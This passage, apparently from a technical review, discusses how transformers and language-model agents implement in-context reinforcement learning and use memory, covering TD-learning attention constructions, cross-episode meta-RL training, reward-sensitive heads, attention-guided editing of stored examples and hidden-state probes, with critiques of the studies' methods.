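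2. The value matrix adds the reward to the discounted next value and subtracts the current value, which gives the TD error of each transition.
3. The head averages these errors by attention weight and adds the result to the token's value estimate.
4. A second head multiplies the same update by $\gamma$ and writes it into the preceding token, for which this location is the next one.

For a location $s$, the update from layer $l$ to the next is

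$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_k K_k(s)\,\delta_k^{(l)},$$

where $K_k(s)$ is the attention weight on transition $k$. Take a loop of three locations, X→Y→Z→X, with a reward of 1 for leaving Z and $\gamma = 0.5$. If attention falls only on transitions from the same location, the estimates develop like this:

| After layer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
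| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| True value | 0.286 | 0.571 | 1.143 |

The attention weights are identical in all four layers because they depend only on the location features, which never change. The contents of the tokens do change from layer to layer, so the head retrieves rewards at layer 1 and the result of three previous rounds of learning by layer 4. A researcher who compared only the attention maps would not see this difference.

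These estimates are guaranteed to approach the true values only if, in the limit of long contexts, each location puts more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention weight on earlier visits to itself. That is 75% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the proven bound ensures at best that 15 layers reduce the error to about 46% of its initial value, plus a term that shrinks as the context grows. Perfect matching would reduce the error to $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%.

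The construction also lets an early transition attend to later ones, because its mask stops tokens from reading the query but isn't causal. Old memories can therefore be updated with rewards found later. An agent like ReLIC couldn't use this construction unchanged.

Xie and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with shared weights on Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. The model learned to add the reward and next value and subtract the current value, as in the construction. Its attention became sharply selective, and the correct update appeared only after attention between matching tokens was already strong enough. The researchers had fixed some of the weights so that the network couldn't overwrite its features or rewards, which made the solution easier to find. The model also estimates values under a fixed way of behaving and does not choose actions.

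Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, add the choice of actions. They implement two algorithms, SARSA and actor–critic, using a single head with linear attention. SARSA estimates the value of each action as $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features for a location and action, and $w$ is the weight vector to be learned. The context includes the current $w$, and the head outputs an improved $w$, which a program outside the transformer uses to choose the next actions.

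Each memory token contains the features $\phi_i$ of one step, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_i^{+}$ of the next step, and the reward $r_i$. The query–key comparison multiplies these by $-w$, $w$ and 1, so the attention weight on memory $i$ before averaging is

$$r_i + \gamma\,w\cdot\phi_i^{+} - w\cdot\phi_i = \delta_i.$$

The weight is the TD error, which the head multiplies by a step size and the features $\phi_i$. The head then averages the products over the memories and adds the result to $w$.

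An attention map of this head would show how wrong the current estimates are about each step. If $w$ starts at zero, only steps with a non-zero reward get weight. Once the estimates fit the data exactly, every weight is zero, even though every memory contributed to the result. Weights can be negative for moves that turned out worse than expected. Classifying this head by its share of attention on old episodes would reveal little about what it does.

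Liang and Lai trained their transformer to imitate the SARSA update, using the correct new $w$ as the target. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the training tasks are varied enough. In small random environments, the trained transformers matched the constructed weights and reached nearly the best possible returns. These results show that attention can perform the updates and learn them when trained on correct examples, but not that an agent trained only to act well would arrive at the same method. Fang and Rajan's model, which learned from correct actions, apparently didn't arrive at it.

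In both accounts, memory tokens can serve as working space. The tokens hold a running value estimate in one account and a tag for the path to reward in the other. The probe comparison between locations A and G would distinguish the two accounts in a trained agent, as would the number of layers the agent needs for distant rewards.

*Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further in separating tokens from experiences. During the forward pass, an encoder first compresses the raw transitions into a smaller set of tokens. An executor then attends only to these tokens and reproduces the values that TD learning would have computed from the full record. The tokens carry increments of the value calculation, which a shared decoder turns back into values for particular locations. A token need not correspond to any single time step, so there may be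 no particular episode that the executor attends to.

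## Language-model agents that reread their own attempts

Developers can give a language-model agent a memory of earlier episodes by pasting the text of those episodes into its prompt. Each episode is often enclosed in a pair of tags, which mark the boundaries that a navigation agent has to infer from position encodings or camera images. Researchers classify the heads as before, by adding up each head's attention over the tokens of each episode.

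Song and colleagues prompt the model with its earlier answers and their rewards, along with an instruction. In one round they tell it to give an answer unlike any of the earlier ones, and in the next to give one that will earn a higher reward. One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24 and gets a reward for each step. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one stored attempt begins with 10 − 4 = 6, for a reward of 3, and continues with 13 − 6 = 7, for a reward of 0, because 7 and 9 can't make 24. The prompt therefore shows which step went wrong as well as that the attempt failed.

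GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 such puzzles within 50 attempts, even though it judged the steps itself. When it made each attempt without seeing the others, it solved 49%. It also did worse when Song and colleagues set all the rewards to 0 or kept only the latest three attempts, so both the reward values and the older attempts helped.

In another test, lucky guesses are a less likely explanation for the improvement. GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers that appeared after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that appear in the answer. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, while the model with a record of its attempts reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. But recall also rises with answer length, so a comparison at equal length would be more convincing.

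### Training a model on several episodes at once

Song and colleagues used language models as their developers had released them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models specifically to learn from earlier attempts. Each training run puts three episodes of the same game into one context, and its reward $R$ is the number of episodes the model wins. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), plays the same game four times and compares each run with the average:

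$$A^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R^{(j)}.$$

It then makes the choices in runs with a positive $A$ more likely. Suppose the four runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 episodes. The last run has $A = 1$, which applies to every move in it, including those in the first episode, even if the model lost it. If the model explored in that episode and won the next two because of what it found, the exploratory moves also become more likely. Training on separate episodes would count the same moves as a failure.

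The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Lin and colleagues then tested the 8-billion-parameter model on two games that it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives success in the third episode, when the model had two earlier attempts in its context:

| Game | Before training | Trained on single episodes | Trained across episodes |
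|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Mastermind is the clearer case because training on single episodes made the model slightly worse, while training across episodes more than doubled its success. In the maze, single-episode training produced most of the gain.

More exploration accounts for only part of the difference. After losing the first episode in the maze, the untrained model visited 1.6 new cells in the second episode, the model trained on single episodes visited 4.1, and the model trained across episodes visited 4.7. The last two explored almost equally, so the advantage of cross-episode training probably comes more from how the model used what it had found. Lin and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 on these two games. To compare model sizes, they chose the version of each model that did best in the third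 episode of the test games, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

They did not examine attention, but one of their transcripts shows why sorting heads is harder in a model that reasons in text. At the start of its third episode in a maze, the model wrote a short summary of where it had gone in the first two and how each had failed, and then chose a different route. A head can read this summary without attending to either of the old episodes. By region it would count as an intra-episode head, although the information came from earlier episodes. The navigation agent could pass information along in a similar way inside its token vectors, but here the intermediate step is visible, and a researcher could delete the summary and see whether the choice changes. (The system prompt did tell the model to make use of earlier episodes, so the summary wasn't entirely its own idea.)

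### Heads that respond to the reward

To learn from its rewards, a language model needs some component that connects each reward with the response it belongs to. Song and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to an earlier response depends on that response's reward. They used Qwen3-32B and a creative-writing task in which the model writes four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence.

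For each of 100 writing tasks, they took five responses from an earlier run and built two prompts. In the baseline prompt, every response has a reward of 1. In the test prompt, each response has a reward of 1 or 10, chosen at random and independently of its quality. If $\bar a_{h,i}$ is the average weight that head $h$ gives to the tokens of response $i$, the quantity of interest is

$$d_{h,i} = \bar a_{h,i}^{\,\text{test}} - \bar a_{h,i}^{\,\text{baseline}}.$$

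Over all 500 responses, $d_{h,i}$ correlated with the reward at the 5% significance level for 597 of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers (about 29%), with each head tested separately. Of these, 249 attended more to high-reward responses and 348 attended more to low-reward ones.

Heads that favour high rewards and heads that favour low rewards are unevenly distributed across the layers. In the six layers nearest the output, about 12 of the 64 heads per layer were significant, and most of these favoured low rewards. In the middle of the tested range, more heads favoured high rewards. Significant heads were most common in the six earliest layers tested, at about 30 per layer, so the layers before them, which Song and colleagues did not test, may well contain more.

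A head that seems to track reward may instead be responding to a response's recency or length. In an ordinary run, later responses tend to have higher rewards because the model improves, and they are also closer to where it writes the next one. A head that attends to recent text would therefore seem to track reward. Assigning rewards at random rules this out because it removes any systematic link between a response's reward and its position, length or wording. Subtracting the baseline also removes the attention that the same response receives when all rewards are equal.

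Because the rewards are random, though, a "successful" response in this experiment is just one with a 10 attached, so the heads respond to the number rather than to good writing.

### What else could produce the correlations

The causal mask limits how a reward can affect attention. In the Game of 24 prompts, each reward comes after the text it refers to. If the writing prompts have the same order, the representations of a response's tokens can't include its reward, because those tokens can't attend to later ones. For a head to attend more to a response because it earned a 10, the head's query must already reflect which response earned that reward. An earlier layer would have to combine the reward with information that identifies the response.

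The analysis also doesn't exclude a simpler possibility. A head's weights sum to 1, so if more attention goes to the reward numbers, less is left for the responses. Suppose a head attends to any 10 in the prompt, and each 10 lowers its attention to all five responses by the same amount $c$. Such a head doesn't distinguish between responses, and with $m$ tens in the prompt, every response has $d = -cm$.

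It would still pass the test. A response with a reward of 10 is in a prompt with three tens on average, its own and half of the other four. A response with a reward of 1 is in a prompt with an average of two. When one pools all 500 responses, the head therefore seems to attend less to those with a high reward, and the correlation is

$$r = -\frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/4}\,\sqrt{5/4}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt 5} \approx -0.45.$$

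With 500 observations, any correlation beyond about ±0.09 is significant at the 5% level. Some of the 348 heads that appear to track failures may be of this kind (assuming the average covers a response's text but not the number after it). Comparing high-reward and low-reward responses *within the same prompt* would solve the problem, since all five responses have the same $d$ in this example. Song and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

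If every test had exactly a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 102 of the 2,048 heads would pass by luck, and roughly 500 of the 597 that passed would be real. But the risk is 5% only if a head's 500 observations are independent, and they aren't, because the five responses in a prompt compete for the same attention. The heads aren't independent of one another either, because they were all tested on the same random rewards. If the tens happened to fall more often on the last response, that could affect hundreds of heads at once, and the number of false alarms could be far from 102. Reassigning the sets of rewards among the 100 prompts many times in the analysis, and counting how many heads pass each time, would give a better estimate of how many pass by chance.

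A correlation can also be significant but tiny. At $r = 0.09$, the reward accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. Song and colleagues report the number of significant heads but not the strength of their correlations, and they do not correct for running 2,048 tests. With the usual strict correction, a head would need a correlation of about 0.19 to count as significant.

They also did not disable any heads. Setting the rewards to 0 showed that the model's improvement depends on the reward values, but the model might use those values through only a few of these 597 heads, or through heads in earlier layers. The next experiment would be to disable the heads that favour high rewards and check whether later answers still improve. As a control, the same number of other heads from the same layers would be disabled.

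### Finding the heads that read a stored example

*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, from July 2026, does include the masking ablation mentioned earlier. Its agents work in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (experiments), and WebShop (buying products that match a description). Before each task, a program finds the most similar task in a store of past examples and puts the full record of that example into the prompt.

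The stored examples are successful expert runs on training tasks, so a head that reads one retrieves from another agent's episode in a similar task, much as ReLIC did when its context held an expert's paths. The test can show how a language model reads an old episode, but not how it learns from its own mistakes.

To find the relevant heads, the researchers needed cases in which they could say what the model ought to read. They collected tasks that the agent failed without a stored example and completed with one. A language model then compared the two runs, picked out the step that had made the difference, and marked the passage in the example that supported it. If $K_i$ is the marked passage in case $i$ and $q_i$ the last token of the prompt just before the decisive step, head $h$ in layer $l$ scores

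$$\text{score}_{l,h} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in K_i} a^{(i)}_{l,h}(q_i \to t),$$

where $a(q_i \to t)$ is the attention weight from $q_i$ to token $t$. This is the query-focused score described earlier, with a single reading position in place of the words of a question.

Only a few heads scored highly, and the researchers used the top five in each model for their later analysis. These heads are all near the middle of each network, in layers 17 and 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B.

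Compared with using the same example for every task, the stored examples raised Qwen's score by 25 points on ALFWorld and 38 on ScienceWorld, and Llama's by 25 and 41. Masking the top heads removed most of these gains, but masking random heads did not.

A loss in performance from masking the heads is much better evidence than a correlation. However, if the same heads also help the agent without a stored example, part of that loss has nothing to do with memory. Masking them without a stored example as well, or blocking only their access to the example, would separate their contribution to memory from their other effects.

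The researchers also seem to have selected Qwen's heads on the same ALFWorld tasks they later used for testing, since they report the same success rates for selection and testing, 41.79% without an example and 70.90% with a stored one. They chose the heads by their attention, not by their effect on success, so the overlap alone can't have produced the result. But it may have made the list of heads fit these tasks better than it would fit new ones.

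### A matrix of memory use

An agent takes many steps and may need a different part of the example at each. The researchers therefore divided each example into segments $s_0, \dots, s_L$, one for each step of the expert, and recorded how much attention each segment received before each of the agent's own steps. The result is a matrix with a row for every segment and a column for every decision. Its entry for segment $\ell$ at step $t$ is

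$$C_{\ell,t} = \frac{n_t}{5}\sum_{h} \sum_{j \in \bar s_\ell} a_h(q_t \to j).$$

The first sum runs over the five selected heads, and $\bar s_\ell$ contains the expert's thought and action at that step, but not the observation, because observations vary widely in length. The factor $n_t$ is the number of tokens in the prompt at step $t$.

This factor corrects for the growth of the prompt as the agent adds its own steps. If the five heads give a segment 8% of their attention on average and the prompt has 3,000 tokens, the entry is 240, so the segment gets as much attention as 240 average tokens. If the prompt later grows to 6,000 tokens and the share falls to 4%, the entry is still 240. For a segment of 40 tokens, this is a lift of 6. Unlike lift, the entry isn't divided by segment length, so a long thought can score higher than a short one with the same attention per token.

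The correction works for a head whose attention to a segment falls in inverse proportion to the prompt's length. But a head with an excellent match may keep half its weight on the same segment however long the prompt gets. Its entry would then rise from 1,500 to 3,000 as the prompt doubled, although its attention hadn't changed. Comparing segments within one column avoids this, because every entry in a column has the same factor.

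To check whether the matrix identifies useful parts of an example, the researchers ranked Qwen's segments by their highest entry in any column. Removing the top 20% from the prompt clearly lowered performance, while removing the bottom 20% had little effect. The attention scores are therefore partly informative about which text matters. However, because the ranking uses the highest entry over the whole run, it may favour segments that the agent reads late, when $n_t$ is large. The test also doesn't show that the agent retrieves the useful text through these five heads.

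### Four patterns of use and misuse

When an agent fails, the matrix can help to distinguish a bad example from a good one that the agent didn't read. A language model first finds the earliest critical mistake and the segment that would have supported the correct action. It then looks at the column of the matrix for that step. The researchers describe three patterns in failed runs and one in successful runs:

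| Pattern | Attention | Change to the stored example |
|---|---|---|
| Attended but wrong | The useful segment gets high attention, but the agent still makes a mistake | Correct or clarify the segment |
| Missed | The useful segment gets little attention, and so do the others | Make the segment more prominent |
| Distracted | Another segment gets high attention | Strengthen the useful segment and limit the scope of the other |
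| Redundant | The segment gets little attention throughout a successful run | Shorten or delete it |

In one ALFWorld run, the agent should have picked up a bar of soap from a countertop at its third step. Segment $s_1$ supported this action, but $s_0$ and $s_2$ received comparable attention, with $s_2$ receiving more than $s_1$. The agent went to a sink instead, as $s_2$ described. The text of the run shows only the wrong move, while the matrix also shows a likely source for it. The recommended repair is to change both $s_1$ and $s_2$. After the edit, the heads attended mainly to $s_1$ at that step.

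The boundaries between the patterns are partly arbitrary. In the ScienceWorld instructions, "high" attention means more than 1.5 times the average at that step and more than half of the largest entry in the whole matrix. In their example, the threshold is 204. The useful segment has an entry of 242 and a neighbouring segment has 208, so the instructions treat the neighbour as a distraction. If the neighbour's entry were 5 points lower, the same failure would count as "attended but wrong", and the editor would leave the neighbour unchanged.

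The matrix also covers only five heads. If none of them attends to a segment, another head may still have done so, as research on other language models suggests, where the set of active retrieval heads changes. A language model also judges from the text which segment the agent should have used, and an error in that judgement would make the diagnosis wrong whatever the attention scores.

### Gains from editing the examples

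The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the stored examples according to these patterns, using training tasks only. The agent then repeated the task with the edited example, and the edit stayed in the store only if the agent succeeded or, after a failure, at least improved by a set amount. The test tasks used the finished store. To see how much the attention scores contributed, the researchers also let Gemini edit the examples from the text alone:

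| Agent and environment | Original examples | Edited from text alone | Edited with attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 51.0 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama, ALFWorld | 26.1 | 37.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 76.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 41.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 |

Editing with attention scores did best in all six cases. In five of them, a third to a half of the total gain went beyond what editing from text achieved, and for Qwen on ScienceWorld nearly all of it did. Some differences are small in absolute terms. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a set of 134 test tasks, so Qwen's 81.3 against 77.6 amounts to five more tasks.

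The version with attention scores also has a second stage, in which Gemini reconsiders the failure and then writes the edit. The version without them skips that stage, so some of the advantage may come from the extra round of reasoning. Giving the second stage attention scores from an unrelated run would show how much the real scores matter.

On WebShop, Qwen scored 51.0 with the original retrieved examples and 60.1 with the fixed example. The edited store improved on the fixed example by less than 4 points. Its examples averaged about 500 tokens, down from 1,370, partly because the editing removed long web pages.

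For Qwen on ALFWorld, the researchers also sorted the results by pattern. Editing with attention scores had its largest advantage over other memory methods when an irrelevant segment had distracted the agent, and its second largest when the agent had missed the useful segment. When the agent had attended to the right segment and still made a mistake, a competing method that summarises examples from their text did better. This is consistent with the text showing misleading wording but not misplaced attention.

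### Probing for the need to remember

An attention map can only show reading from tokens that are in the context. Many agents delete or summarise older text to save space, so the information they need may be outside the context. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal state reflects, before the agent acts, a need to compress the history so far or to recall evidence that is no longer in the context.

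Their data consist of 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs on 600 questions. A language model labelled the points at which the agent ought to compress or recall. The researchers then took the final hidden state $h$ of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token before the action, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and trained a linear probe for each need:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The model's weights stayed fixed, and all runs on the same question were kept together in either the training data or the test data. Wang and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen point with the need scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

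| Information available | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same, plus the type of the last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Hidden state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length alone accounts for most of the accuracy in predicting compression, as expected for a decision about whether a history has become too long. Length and number of turns barely help predict recall, but the hidden state is clearly informative. A small non-linear probe did no better than the linear one, so the information is easy to read out.

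AUROC for the compression probes rose with depth and was highest at the end of the network. For the recall probes, it was highest at layer 16, at 0.780, but the results varied by more than 0.05 across the five random splits of the data, so the exact layer is unreliable.

Most of the recall signal may reflect the kind of task, because some tasks require more looking back than others. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the task and system instructions, a probe still reached 0.717 for recall, while a comparable probe with the full history reached 0.780. These instructions hardly change during a run, so they contain little information about *when* an agent needs old evidence. Testing the probe only on pairs of points from the same run would show how well it detects that timing.

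For compression, the instructions alone gave only 0.604. Adding the two most recent interactions raised this to 0.776 with about a quarter of the full context's tokens. The probe evidently depends here on what the agent has recently done.

Another limitation is that the labels record where a language model judged that compression or recall would help, not where it did help. Wang and colleagues describe their results as predictive, not causal.

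Probes and attention maps therefore show different things about memory. An attention map shows where a head read, and the memory-use matrix can show that an agent read the wrong segment. But if the right evidence has left the context, the map has no token for it, and low attention to everything else could have many causes. A probe can detect that something is missing because its input is the state that all the layers together produce. It can't show which tokens or heads produced that state, or whether the next action depends on it. The two could be combined by checking where the retrieval heads attend when the recall probe gives a high score. If they mostly attend to a sink at those points, as they do in language models that make up an answer, that would suggest the search found nothing.

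Wang and colleagues built the compression probe into a working system. When at least three of its five probes favor compression, the system replaces older interactions with a stored summary that it can retrieve later. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 73% fewer tokens with this system and scored almost the same, 69.4 against 69.9. Switching off retrieval in a separate run lowered the score from 70.0 to 63.7, so the agent needed some of the old material.

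This system does not use the recall probe; it retrieves three summaries whenever any are available. The hidden state comes from Qwen3.5-9B even when another model performs the task, so the compression probe then uses a second model's representation of the agent's situation. A simple length rule predicts the compression labels nearly as well as the probe, so the system still needs to be compared with an otherwise identical one that uses such a rule to decide when to compress.
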